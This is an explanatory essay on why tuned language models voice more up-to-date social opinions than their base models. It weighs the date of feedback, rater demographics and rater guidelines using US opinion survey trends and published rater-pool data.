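# Why tuned language models sound more contemporary: separating the date of feedback from the makeup of the raters

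## Three explanations for a tuned model's contemporary opinions

Developers first train a large language model on a very large body of writing, from which it learns which words tend to follow which. The result is a *base model*. In *post-training*, they train it further on example answers and on judgments about which answers are better, until it behaves like an assistant. It is then a *tuned model*. The base and tuned models often give different opinions on social and political questions, and the tuned model's can look more up to date. The date of the feedback might explain this, since people who judge answers in a given year bring that year's attitudes with them. Other possible explanations are the kind of people who judged the answers and the written rules they followed.

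Since the 1930s, American pollsters have asked whether people approve of a married woman working in business or industry if her husband can support her. Gallup's *A Sea Change in Support for Working Women* reports 72% disapproval in 1936, 55% approval in 1969 and 81% approval in a 1998 poll by another organisation. When YouGov asked again in October 2025, 88% approved.

We can give a model the same poll. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, read a model's opinion from the probabilities it gives to the answer options. In an invented example, a base model puts 70% on "approve" and its tuned model puts 97% there. In free text, the base model in this example might produce "it depends on whether the home suffers", and the tuned model "that is her decision to make". The base model's 70% would match the American public's approval in some year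 between 1969 and 1998, while the tuned model's 97% is higher than the public's approval even in 2025. The *value shift* is the difference between the two models' answers, here 27 points.

Real value shifts take this form too. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether to stop immigration. The base model's response was neutral, while the final model's favoured immigration.

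### What happens in post-training

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described a sequence that has since become standard, and applied it to OpenAI's base model GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors as their *rater pool*. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked the model's alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a *reward model*, a second model that scores answers, to predict which ones the contractors would prefer. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model so that its answers scored higher.

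Learning from rankings in this way is called *preference optimization*, and this version of it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual algorithm includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its fine-tuned version. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization learn from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. The stages may not affect opinions equally. In experiments by Bhatia and colleagues, fine-tuning set most of the values.

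The contractors' ratings reflected more than their own tastes, because the researchers wrote *guidelines* for them and answered their questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. In many current datasets, an *AI judge*, a model that rates answers in a person's place, does all the rating. Bhatia and colleagues point out that widely used preference data is often written and scored by machines. This complicates the date of feedback, because an AI judge's ratings presumably derive from the text and feedback in its own training. A rating it produces in 2026 could therefore reflect attitudes from several years earlier.

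### What "more contemporary" can mean

Sometimes a tuned model sounds contemporary only in its vocabulary and tone. A model that writes "partner" and "work-life balance" sounds recent even if its opinion of working wives dates from 1936. Post-training may well cause much of this change in style. Bhatia and colleagues examined two popular preference datasets and found that the preferred and rejected answers differed mostly in length, tone or writing style, and very little in stance. Changes in style are not considered here because they don't change the model's values.

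Two readings do concern values. A tuned model may be closer than its base model to the newest survey result, or it may be further along a long trend. On the question about working wives, these are nearly the same, because approval rose for decades and then stayed high. They can differ on other questions, such as *fefam* in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. It covers whether it is much better for everyone if the man achieves outside the home and the woman takes care of home and family. Among people who picked one of the four answers, about 34% disagreed in 1977, 80% in 2021 and 70% in 2024 (unweighted shares, calculated from the published counts). The 2021 peak may be partly due to method, since people who skipped the question on the web first appear in the counts that year. Still, a model with 80% on "disagree" would be further along the trend, while a model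 with 70% would be closer to the latest survey, so calling either one "more contemporary" is ambiguous unless the sense is specified.

A tuned model can also move along a trend without learning anyone's attitudes. Tuned models tend to give the most common answer nearly every time instead of in proportion to its support, which is known as *sharpening*. Santurkar and colleagues found that one tuned OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Sharpening alone could explain the invented move from 70% to 97%, since the majority answer was already "approve" and post-training would only have made it near-certain. On a question where the base model leans towards the traditional answer, sharpening would make the tuned model look older.

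### Three what-if questions

Suppose a developer can rerun post-training from the same base model as many times as they like. Let A(d, r, g) be the share of "approve" in the tuned model's answers after feedback given at date *d*, by raters of kind *r*, under guidelines *g*. Each explanation then becomes a question about how A would change if only *d*, only *r* or only *g* were different.

The *period effect* is the change in A if the same kind of people had rated under the same guidelines at another date, or A(d₂, r, g) − A(d₁, r, g). "The same kind of people" means a pool with the same mix of ages, schooling and politics, not the same individuals, since they would be older by the later date.

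The *population effect* is how much A would change if different people had rated at the same date under the same guidelines, or A(d, r₂, g) − A(d, r₁, g). The *guideline effect* is the change when only the guidelines differ, or A(d, r, g₂) − A(d, r, g₁). If a company rewrites its guidelines in 2026 because its staff now think differently about gender, the resulting change in A is a guideline effect, even though the passage of time caused the rewrite.

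A researcher normally has only one base model and one tuned model. If B is the base model's answer, the value shift is A(d, r, g) − B. B comes from no feedback, so going from B to A introduces a date, a rater pool and a set of guidelines all at once, along with sharpening. A shift of 27 points could be all period effect, or 5 points of period, 10 of population and 12 of guidelines, or a large guideline effect partly offset by a small population effect in the other direction. Asking more questions does not by itself help, because each question has its own three unknowns. The effects also may not simply add up. If a strict rule told raters to mark down any answer that takes a side, it would hardly matter who the raters were, so the population effect would shrink.

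Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) faced a similar problem in *Time Machine Experiments*, which studied how talking to a model with no knowledge of the world after 1930 changes people's picture of the past. Their 240 participants used either Talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1930, or the current model gpt-5.5. Talkie is also much smaller and worse at keeping a long conversation coherent, and the researchers concede that no available model differs from a historically bounded one only in its cutoff date. They reduced the influence of these other differences with a structured task that depended less on conversation, but an effect in their data still can't be attributed to the date alone. Comparisons of base and tuned models have the same problem and fewer safeguards against it.

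### The case for each explanation

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, culture and demographics among the things that change human ratings, and names "annotator drift", in which labels change over time, as a common source of error. All three explanations are therefore plausible, but the book does not estimate how much each one contributes. Labels can also drift without any change in society, because raters tire or reread the rules.

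The history of public opinion supports the period explanation, since approval of working wives went from a small minority to a large majority within living memory. How much of this change could affect a model depends on the dates compared. Approval rose by 26 points between 1969 and 1998, or about 0.9 points a year, so even at that pace, feedback collected three years later would reflect less than 3 points of change. More recently the pace has been far slower. YouGov cites a 1993 poll with 86% approval, only two points below its own 2025 result. A large period effect on this question therefore requires a long gap. Such a gap may exist between a base model's text, which can go back many decades, and the feedback, which is all recent. This seems the most promising form of the period explanation, but nobody can run that comparison with living raters.

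Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) make the usual argument for the population explanation in *ALPHA*, a paper on training models with data about who responds to which advertisements. They write that models trained with human feedback often internalise the values of annotators who are "predominantly young, liberal, well-educated, and non-religious". They cite earlier studies for this claim but give no count of raters. One of those studies, by Santurkar and colleagues, compared nine models with 60 American demographic groups on 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls, scoring similarity from 0 to 1. OpenAI's base model davinci was about equally similar to conservatives (0.773) and liberals (0.774). The tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.683 and 0.721, so it had moved away from both groups, and further from conservatives. Across models, the best-matching groups shifted towards liberal,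 educated and wealthy people.

That is good evidence about the models' answers but only indirect evidence about the raters, because the comparison is between models and survey groups and leaves out the raters' own opinions. A period effect could produce the same result. If the whole public is moving towards a position that liberals or graduates reached first, a model with later attitudes will resemble liberals and graduates, whoever rated its answers. The claim about raters may still be true, but any existing records of actual rater pools are more direct evidence on it than a poll of a model.

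Being young and being liberal also don't always push opinions in the same direction. In the YouGov poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to approve of a wife working (93% to 83%), as expected, but people aged 65 and over were more likely to approve than adults under 30 (94% to 85%). (The margin of error is about 4 points for the whole sample and larger for these subgroups.) In 1969, according to Gallup, adults in their twenties were the more supportive group. Today, if a pool of raters were young and liberal, their politics would pull a model's answer to this question toward approval and their age would pull it away.

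The guideline explanation gets less attention and is perhaps the easiest to believe. For example, a hypothetical rule against demeaning generalisations about women would lead a conscientious rater of any age, politics or decade to mark down "a wife belongs at home". Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as well as the contractors', because they had written the instructions, and that the effect of different instructions needed more study. They had also chosen contractors partly by how often the contractors agreed with them on a trial task, so the make-up of the pool was tied to the rules before any rating began. Four years later, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) still lists the influence of instructions on annotators as an open empirical question.

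Research on how people answer questions gives a further reason to think the guidelines influence ratings. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that raters often have no settled view and form one on the spot from cues in the context. In two feedback datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If many ratings are formed on the spot, the wording of the instructions is an obvious cue, and a rater's age or party will predict their ratings less well than one would expect. This is an inference from the results, which do not test guidelines directly.

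### Why the answer matters in practice

Each effect calls for a different fix. If a model's opinions reflect the year of its feedback, they will go stale, and the developer should collect new feedback at intervals from similar people under the same rules. If they reflect the makeup of the raters, the developer has to change who it hires, because the same recruitment channels will produce the same lean in newer feedback. Neither newer feedback nor different raters will fix a guideline effect, because raters who follow the old rules will reproduce the old answers, so the developer has to rewrite the rules. When an AI judge supplies the feedback, even newly collected feedback may reflect older opinions unless the judge is new too.

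A skewed rater pool may not need correcting. Santurkar and colleagues warn that an exact match with public opinion may not be desirable. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three roles for raters, who can extend the researchers' judgment, supply evidence, or exercise legitimate authority of their own. A developer who wants raters only to extend the design team's judgment has little reason to mind a skewed pool, provided the raters apply the rules as intended, but a developer who claims that the raters decide on behalf of the public has strong reason to mind.

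The three explanations are hardest to separate when a developer changes everything at once. A new round of feedback often comes with a new year, a new contractor and a revised rulebook. If the model's answers then move closer to the latest polls, nobody can tell which of the three explains the shift.

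## How opinion surveys tie the year to age, education and politics

Young, educated and liberal people often hold opinions that the wider public reaches only years later. If most raters are such people, a model tuned on their feedback can match polls from a later year than the one in which they gave it. How much later depends on the question, and we can estimate it from long-running surveys. The main one for the United States is the General Social Survey (GSS), whose interviewers have asked new samples of adults many of the same questions since 1972.

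Allen Downey, in *Chasing the Overton Window*, picked 15 GSS questions on which self-described liberals and conservatives differ widely, on subjects such as abortion, school prayer and the death penalty. He then estimated how many conservative answers each respondent would give. In 1974 the average liberal would have given 6.8. Someone who never changed those opinions would have matched the average moderate in 2000 and come close to the average conservative in 2021, who would have given 7.0.

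By 2021 the liberals' average had fallen to about 3.1, against about 5.2 for all respondents. The overall average fell by about 0.06 answers a year over the half-century. At that pace, the public would take around 35 years to reach the liberals' 2021 average. Downey chose these questions because they divide liberals from conservatives, so the liberals' lead is probably shorter on most other subjects.

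### Trends and group gaps on particular questions

Support for same-sex marriage in the GSS rose by 45 points between 1988 and 2014, the first year with a majority, according to the AP-NORC Center's *Same-Sex Marriage and Gay Rights*. The latest GSS figure is 63%, according to iNFOnews.ca's *How US adults' views on same-sex marriage have changed*. A separate survey by the polling organisation PRRI (2025) found 67% support in 2024, up from 54% in 2014. In 2024, 83% of Democrats, 72% of independents and 50% of Republicans were in favour, so support among Republicans was still lower than it had been among the public as a whole in 2014. PRRI's *Where Americans of Every Age Stand on Same-sex Marriage*, an analysis of 40,000 interviews, found that support was 73% among 18-year-olds and fell by about seven points for every ten years of age.

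A Gallup (2024) poll on a related question is more useful for education. It found that 64% of adults called same-sex relations morally acceptable, including 76% of the most educated of three groups and 51% of the least educated. The youngest and oldest groups were closer together, at 72% and 57%, while Democrats and Republicans were further apart, at 81% and 40%. A rater pool with an ordinary spread of ages could still be much more accepting than the public if most of its members had degrees.

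Views on women's roles have also changed greatly over the long run. The share of respondents who disagreed with the statement about men achieving outside the home roughly doubled between 1977 and 2024. The political gaps look smaller. On another GSS question, 21% of liberals, 28% of moderates and 33% of conservatives agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women, according to Downey's figures for the whole run of the survey.

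Respondents to the open-housing question choose between a law that lets homeowners refuse to sell to someone because of race and a law that forbids it. Downey reports in *You Would Choose Now* that about 65% chose the owner's right to discriminate in 1973 and fewer than 20% did in 2024. Almost 80% of people born in the 1900s and 1910s chose it in 1973, compared with fewer than 20% of people born in the 2000s in 2024. Over the whole run of the survey, 28% of liberals, 37% of moderates and 42% of conservatives chose it.

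Views on open housing differ mostly among generations born between 1900 and 1960, and barely differ among later ones. In *A New Compendium of Trends in the General Social Survey, 1972–2018* (2020), the sociologist Michael Hout found that each generation born in the first two-thirds of the twentieth century was more likely than the last to reject the traditional division of roles between men and women, but that the trend then stalled. On both subjects, a pool of 25-year-olds would therefore hold views much like those of a pool of 50-year-olds. Even on same-sex marriage, the Survey Center on American Life (2026) found no noticeable difference between men born in the 2000s and men born in the 1980s. When people describe raters as young, educated and liberal, age may explain less about the raters' views than education and politics do.

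### Replacement and changed minds

Public opinion can change because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different opinions reach adulthood. Repeated surveys can distinguish the two by following *cohorts*, groups of people born in the same years. If people change their minds, the answers of a cohort, such as people born in 1950, will differ from one survey to the next. If opinion changes only because younger people replace older ones, each cohort's answers stay the same, and the average changes because the mix of cohorts changes.

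Hout compared birth year and survey year across 276 repeated GSS items, which include behaviours such as newspaper reading as well as attitudes. For each item, he measured how much the survey year adds to a prediction of people's answers once their birth year is known, and vice versa. He sorted birth years into 32 groups to match the number of surveys, so that neither predictor had an unfair advantage. Differences between cohorts were larger than differences between survey years on 69% of items. Hout (2022) got 69% again in a later version with 283 variables, *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*.

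The proportions vary a lot between questions. The figures below, from Hout's 2020 comparison, can be read like correlations, where 0 means the predictor adds nothing.

| GSS item | Added by survey year | Added by birth year |
|---|---|---|
| Man works, woman stays home | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Ban on housing discrimination | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Same-sex marriage | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Legal marijuana | 0.19 | 0.18 |
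| Confidence in the press | 0.22 | 0.04 |

Most of the change in attitudes toward the division of roles between men and women came from younger generations replacing older ones. Support for legalising marijuana, however, rose from 36% to 65% between 2006 and 2018, far too fast for replacement alone to explain, and Hout attributes most of that rise to people changing their minds.

We can check the even split on same-sex marriage with the PRRI figures. Support rose by 1.3 points a year between 2014 and 2024, and people one year younger were about 0.7 points more supportive. The typical respondent's birth year moves forward by about one each year, so if aging alone doesn't change views, generational replacement raises support by about 0.7 points a year. The remaining half or so of the rise would then come from people changing their minds. This calculation is rough because the two figures come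 from different sets of interviews, but it agrees with Hout's.

Other estimates differ, partly because researchers ask about different things. Downey writes that replacement mattered about five times as much as changed minds on the 15-question score, but in his regression the coefficient on birth year is only 3.3 times the one on survey year. For attitudes to homosexuality, he attributed about one third of the change to replacement and two thirds to changed minds. Vaisey (2023), in *How common is opinion change*, attributes about 85% of the change in attitudes to interracial marriage to replacement.

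Rising education also makes the public of a later year more like the graduates of an earlier one. In *A Generation of Attitude Trends Among U.S. Householders* (2011), Davis compared 43 attitudes between the 1970s and the late 2000s and found that more schooling and the replacement of older cohorts both made opinion more liberal, while the remaining changes were mildly conservative. Hout's later results suggest that schooling explains less of the change, because the overall pattern hardly moved when he adjusted for education together with gender, race, immigration and place. The adjustment did affect some items, including the one about men and politics.

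Research that follows the same individuals supports the view that adults rarely change their minds for good. In *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, Kiley and Vaisey (2020) used GSS respondents who were interviewed three times over four years. If people changed their minds between the first two interviews, their third answer should be closer to their second than to their first, but if they only waver around a settled view, the first two answers should predict the third equally well. Wavering better described the answers on most items, and lasting changes were more common on prominent public issues such as gay rights. Using the ordinary GSS samples, *Cultural Fragmentation or Acquired Dispositions?* (Vaisey and Lizardo, 2016) had also found that most attitudes fit a pattern in which people form their views early and keep them. Rosenfeld's *Moving a Mountain*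 likewise treats the rapid change on same-sex marriage as an exception among generally stable American attitudes.

Replacement matters for models because it makes the date of feedback and the age of the raters interchangeable. Suppose people's answers to some question depend only on when they were born. A developer who uses 40-year-old raters in 2026 gets the opinions of people born in 1986. To get the opinions of people born in 1996, the developer could hire 40-year-olds in 2036 or 30-year-olds in 2026. The two pools would give the same answers, so nobody could tell from the tuned model which one had supplied the feedback.

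If people of all ages change their minds together, the raters' ages make no difference and only the date of the feedback matters. On questions like marijuana, a researcher therefore has a better chance of distinguishing the effect of late feedback from that of young raters than on questions about men's and women's roles.

### Partisans who move at different times

A difference in politics can similarly look like a difference in date if conservatives eventually follow liberals. Baldassarri and Park (2020) argued in *Was There a Culture War?* that conservatives mostly have done so on moral issues. Democrats and Republicans both became more liberal, but Democrats moved earlier and faster. The parties can therefore appear to be polarising when Republicans are following the same trend later.

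Support for same-sex marriage followed this course for years. According to the Pew Research Center, liberal Democrats were the only ideological group with a majority in favour in 2005, and by 2015 every group except conservative Republicans had one. The political scientist Ryan Burge, in *There's A Backlash Against Same-Sex Marriage Among Growing Group Of Christians*, dates majority support among Democrats to 2008 and among Republicans to about ten years later. On this evidence, a pool of Democratic raters in 2008 would have produced answers about same-sex marriage that matched the majority view among Republicans in 2018.

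The argument has two weak points. First, a party that is late can also reverse direction. Republican support has dropped from a record 55% in 2021 and 2022 to about 40%, according to iNFOnews.ca, and Fortune (2026) reports that overall support in Gallup's polls has slipped from 71% to 65%. Second, even if both groups move in the same direction, the late group may never catch up. On Downey's 15 questions, conservatives gave about 1.9 fewer conservative answers by the end of the period than at the start, while liberals gave about 3.4 fewer, and the distance between them grew from 2.5 answers in 1974 to 3.9 in 2021. Surveys to date can't show whether conservatives will catch up later or stop short, because that depends on how their views change from here.

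A liberal rater pool gives a tuned model an early version of the public's future opinions if conservatives are following liberals with a delay. If conservatives have stopped shifting, the model gets liberal opinions that the public as a whole may not come to share.

### The age-period-cohort problem

The comparisons so far have mostly ignored that people's opinions may change as they get older. Survey researchers distinguish an age effect, a cohort effect of the year of birth, and an effect of the survey year. They call the last a period effect, but we call it the *year effect* here to avoid confusion with the period effect on a tuned model. The three effects are hard to separate because a person's age is always the survey year minus the birth year, so any two of these determine the third.

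Here is an invented example, with the percentage who support some policy:

| Age | 1990 survey | 2010 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40% (born 1960) | 60% (born 1980) |
| 50 | 20% (born 1940) | 40% (born 1960) |

One explanation is that only the year of birth matters. Support rises by one point with each later year of birth, from 20% for people born in 1940 to 40% for 1960 and 60% for 1980, and nobody changes their mind. Another explanation has no cohort effect. Each calendar year adds one point to everyone's support, and each year of age takes one away. People born in 1960 then gain 20 points from the passing of time and lose 20 by growing older, so they stay at 40%. Both explanations fit all four numbers in the table exactly.

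The same thing happens with any number of surveys. Write *a* for the change in support per year of age, *p* for the change per survey year and *c* for the change per birth year:

support = constant + a × age + p × survey year + c × birth year

If we add any number to *a* and *c* and subtract it from *p*, every prediction stays the same, because age − survey year + birth year is always zero. A larger sample doesn't change this. Bends in the data, such as a sudden change after one event, can still help separate the effects, because no straight-line adjustment can cancel a bend. Only the straight-line parts of the three effects require a further assumption to separate.

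Researchers often assume that one of the three effects is zero. Fosse and Winship (2019), in *Bounding Analyses of Age-Period-Cohort Effects*, showed how to use weaker assumptions to get a range instead of a single answer. In the invented example, the data fix two sums, *a* + *p* = 0 and *p* + *c* = 1. If we assume that later birth never lowers support and that age never raises it, *p* must be between 0 and 1, which is still a wide range. If we also have reason to believe that each year of age lowers support by at most 0.2 points, *p* is between 0 and 0.2 and *c* is between 0.8 and 1. The range is correct only if the assumptions are, but readers can see how much each assumption narrows it and reject any they find implausible.

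In Downey's data, older people give more conservative answers, from an average of 5.7 at age 18 to 8.7 at age 89. Yet no cohort clearly became more conservative as it aged, and most became more liberal. He reasonably concludes that the age difference is a cohort effect, but the same figures would appear if aging made people slightly more conservative while social change made everyone more liberal.

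His regression leaves out age and finds that conservative answers fall by 0.050 per later birth year and 0.015 per survey year. If each year of age added 0.01 conservative answers, or half an answer over 50 years of adult life, the cohort effect would shrink to 0.040 and the year effect would grow to 0.025. Cohort replacement would then matter 1.6 times as much as the year effect, down from 3.3 times, and the regression would fit exactly as well.

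Hout also left age out of his models. As a check, he tested whether the cohorts' paths over time differed in shape, and found clear differences on only 25 of 283 variables. The test can detect nonlinear age effects, such as those of retirement, but not a steady drift with age. His finding that cohorts differ more than survey years is therefore safe as a description but less safe as an explanation.

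For the question about models, most of this turns out to be harmless. The period effect compares raters of the same ages at two dates. Since their birth years move forward with the calendar, it depends on *p* + *c*. The effect of hiring raters who are one year younger at the same date depends on *c* − *a*. Surveys can measure both sums, however the three parts divide up. (Going back to the same individuals years later would measure *a* + *p*, which is something else again.)

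On Downey's 15 questions, feedback from people of the same ages would contain about 0.065 fewer conservative answers for each year later it was collected. Feedback collected in the same year would contain about 0.050 fewer for each year younger the raters were. Feedback from raters ten years younger would therefore look like feedback collected almost eight years later. Both figures are sums that include *c*, which is why the age of the raters and the date of the feedback are easy to confuse.

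### Turning a group gap into years

The same conversion works for education and politics. Suppose support for some policy rises by 1 point a year, and one group stands 20 points above the public. A tuned model gives an answer 10 points above the level in the polls at the date of its base model's text. Ten years of change would account for that. So would a pool drawn half from the group and half from people at the public average, with no change in the date at all. In general,

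equivalent years = share of the pool from the group × group gap ÷ yearly trend

when the rest of the pool matches the public average. The next table applies this to a pool drawn entirely from the group. Where the gap comes from Downey, it is an average over the whole run of the GSS, so it may differ from the gap today.

| Question | Yearly trend | Group's lead over the public | Equivalent years |
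|---|---|---|---|
| Legal marijuana | 2.4 points, 2006–2018 (Hout) | Liberals, 14 points (Downey) | 6 |
| Same-sex relations | 1.6 points, 1990–2021 (GSS) | Most educated, 12 points (Gallup) | 8 |
| Open housing | 0.9 points, 1973–2024 (Downey) | Liberals, 10 points (Downey) | 11 |
| Same-sex marriage | 1.3 points, 2014–2024 (PRRI) | Democrats, 16 points (PRRI) | 12 |
| Working wives | 0.06 points, 1993–2025 (YouGov) | Democrats, 5 points (YouGov) | 80 |

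The row on same-sex relations combines two different questions, so it gives only a rough idea of how much difference an educated pool of raters makes. Its trend comes from *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026), which lists a rise from 13% to 62% in the share of GSS respondents who call such relations "not wrong at all".

The result for working wives looks absurd because the trend is so flat that a gap of five points takes generations to close. The conversion is even less meaningful for abortion. Abortion had the widest gap between liberals and conservatives of Downey's 15 questions, at 28 points, but ranked only 237th out of 283 for change in Hout's comparison. A liberal pool of raters doesn't match any particular year on abortion, because public opinion hasn't been moving towards the liberal position.

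Adding up the leads of young people, graduates and liberals would also be a mistake, because many people belong to all three groups and the sum would count part of their lead more than once. The right figure is the gap between the public and young, liberal graduates, which a published table with one characteristic per column doesn't contain.

A small pool of raters can differ considerably from the public by chance. In Hout's analysis, birth year and survey year together account for only about 4% of the variation in an average GSS item, so people of the same age in the same year still disagree about most things. If a developer picked 40 raters at random from an evenly split public, roughly the number who worked for Ouyang and colleagues, the share on one side would typically differ from 50% by about 8 points. On same-sex marriage, that equals six years of change in public opinion, in either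 direction.

### When a new survey method looks like a new opinion

All these conversions assume that the polls measure the same thing each year. Until 2018, GSS interviewers spoke to most respondents face to face, though the share of people who agreed to take part fell from 80% to 60% over the decades. In 2021 the survey mixed web, telephone and in-person interviews, and since 2022 it has relied mainly on the web. Ghenis points out that people may be more candid about sensitive subjects on a web form than in front of an interviewer, so part of the change between 2021 and 2024 may come from the method. He did not correct for this because the survey's organisers had published no official way to convert between the two methods.

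An error of this kind can equal many years of change in opinion. On the question about men achieving outside the home, the share who disagreed fell by 10 points between 2021 and 2024. The long-run trend is a rise of about 0.8 points a year, so the fall cancels about 13 years of it. Nobody knows how much of the fall reflects a real change in opinion.

The choice of poll also affects how contemporary a model appears. In 2025 about 7 in 10 Americans told Gallup that the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid, while in the latest GSS 63% agreed that same-sex couples should have the right to marry. At PRRI's rate of 1.3 points a year, that gap equals about five years of change. A tuned model whose answers showed 70% support for same-sex marriage would look up to date compared with the Gallup figure but about five years ahead compared with the GSS.

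## Who gave the feedback, when, and under what instructions

We can convert a group's lead into years only if we know what share of the raters belonged to that group. Developers published some such figures for early tuned models, but far fewer for recent ones.

About 40 contractors gave feedback for InstructGPT, the tuned models that Ouyang and colleagues developed at OpenAI. A month after their paper came out, Anthropic's researchers published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and freelancers through Upwork. Volunteers supplied the data for *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), an open-source project.

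Three later collections gave raters more freedom. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) drew on 1,500 people recruited through Prolific, a platform that supplies participants for online studies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents the Community Alignment dataset, collected at Meta. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a French government website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer.

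| Collection | Date of feedback | Raters | Age, education, politics | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | By March 2022 | About 40 contractors, many from outside the US | Of 19 who answered a survey, 14 under 35 and 17 with a degree; no question on politics | Detailed; changed during the project |
| Anthropic | By April 2022 | Mostly US crowdworkers; about 20 people gave most of the data | About 80% aged 45 or under; over 70% with a degree | Mostly the workers' own intuitions |
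| OpenAssistant | By April 2023 | Volunteers, 270 of whom answered a survey | Mostly men; mixed education | Project guidelines |
| PRISM | 22 November to 22 December 2023 | 1,500 people, born in 75 countries | More educated than average; no question on politics | No rules on what makes a good answer |
| Community Alignment | April–May and September–October 2025 | 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | Balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | Personal opinion only |
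| compar:IA | Since October 2024 | Self-selected visitors, with over 250,000 votes by February 2026 | No data | Own preference |

"By" marks the month of publication, so the raters worked some time earlier. The ages and degrees in Anthropic's row come from *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents. The OpenAssistant figures are weaker than the number of answers suggests, because the project announced its survey on its Discord channel, where the most active contributors were most likely to see it and respond.

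Developers who describe their raters don't always explain why they chose them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* finds that technical reports often give partial reasons, or none, for how a developer picked its raters and worded their instructions.

### How young and how educated the raters were

The InstructGPT survey was voluntary and anonymous, and fewer than half of the contractors answered it. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of the answers on nationality, and Americans 17%. These percentages fit 18 answers, three of them from Americans.

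The respondents were young and educated, but we know much less about the whole pool. The share of the pool under 35 could be anywhere from about 35%, if every contractor who didn't answer the survey was 35 or older, to about 88%, if all of them were younger.

Other early pools were less young. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) lists the ages of the Americans who rated a chatbot's answers for safety, and 45% were under 35. In DeepMind's *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), all the raters lived in the United Kingdom and 48% were under 35. About 32% of American adults are under 35, according to census figures in *Chain of Alignment* (2024). The gap is larger for people aged 55 and over, who made up about 15% of Google's pool and 12% of DeepMind's, compared with 37% of American adults.

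Nearly all of these pools consisted mostly of educated people. In Google's, 77% had a college or graduate degree. Anthropic also hired 324 Americans to provoke its models into harmful answers. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that 66% of the 115 who filled in a questionnaire had at least a college degree, compared with 32.9% in the census.

We can estimate the effect of raters' education from Gallup's 2024 figures on same-sex relations, which 76% of the most educated group and 64% of the public accepted. If that group is roughly the third of adults with a degree, acceptance among everyone else was about 58%. In a pool with 70% graduates, acceptance would then be about 71%, or 7 points above the public. At the long-run trend of 1.6 points a year, that gap looks like about four years of change. This is a sizeable effect from education alone, but the estimate applies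 only to American raters.

### What the records show about politics

Of the three terms in "young, educated and liberal", "liberal" has the least evidence. The surveys for InstructGPT and PRISM had no question on politics, and the summary of Anthropic's pool in *Decoding Alignment* gives no figure for raters' politics.

Evidence about the politics of Anthropic's workers is indirect and comes from similar workers. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a work on using crowds against misinformation, reports on 200 Americans from Mechanical Turk. Of these, 33% called themselves liberal, 22% moderate and 16% conservative, while 46% were Democrats and 28% Republicans. Yet 40% supported a wall on the southern border. Anthropic's workers came largely from the same marketplace, so a liberal lean among them is plausible.

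The average worker on the marketplace may not represent the people who produced Anthropic's data, though. At one stage about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of it, and the researchers kept working with a group they chose for the sophistication and variety of their conversations. In a random sample of 20 people from a politically evenly split public, the share on one side would typically differ from 50% by about 11 percentage points. Half a dozen prolific conservatives could have given the data a conservative lean without anyone outside the company knowing.

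Newer panels fit the stereotype less well. *Chain of Alignment* used a Prolific sample matched to American adults by age, gender and party. The sample still had slightly more graduates than the public and far fewer Protestants (31% against 46%). By the calculation above, the extra graduates would add only about 2 points on same-sex relations, though the missing Protestants might add more.

*Position* (2026) argues for alignment methods that mirror human reasoning. Only 10% of its participants were aged 18 to 30, while 35% were over 50. About 60% had at least a bachelor's degree. They averaged 3.8 on social issues, on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), which is just to the liberal side of the midpoint. Both panels took part in research studies, so we can't infer from them who rates answers for commercial models.

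### What "liberal" means for an international pool

Most InstructGPT respondents came from countries where the American division between liberals and conservatives may not fit. An American who favours gun control probably also favours abortion rights, but those opinions need not go together in Manila or Dhaka. A 28-year-old graduate in Bangladesh might be liberal compared with her neighbours but more traditional about marriage than the average American Republican. Differences between groups in American surveys can't show whether this is true.

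This makes it harder to explain why Santurkar and colleagues found the tuned model text-davinci-003 closer to American liberals than to conservatives. If its raters resembled the InstructGPT respondents, very few of them were American liberals. The lean would then more likely come from the instructions or from how OpenAI selected its contractors. However, text-davinci-003 is a later model, and OpenAI may have used different raters for it.

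The selection process could have favoured certain views. OpenAI's researchers could not legally hire by demographic group, so they tested candidates instead. In one test, candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, including political text, and needed to agree with the researchers' own flags roughly 75% of the time to pass. Contractors who passed, whatever their country, had therefore shown a sense of what is offensive that was fairly close to the researchers'.

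Some evidence suggests that this screening did not matter much for general quality. Unscreened contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers about as strongly as screened ones did. But only about 1% of the prompts in the ranking data asked for a moral judgment, and about 8% asked for opinionated content, so raters who disagreed about marriage could still agree on most comparisons, such as which summary of a news article is better.

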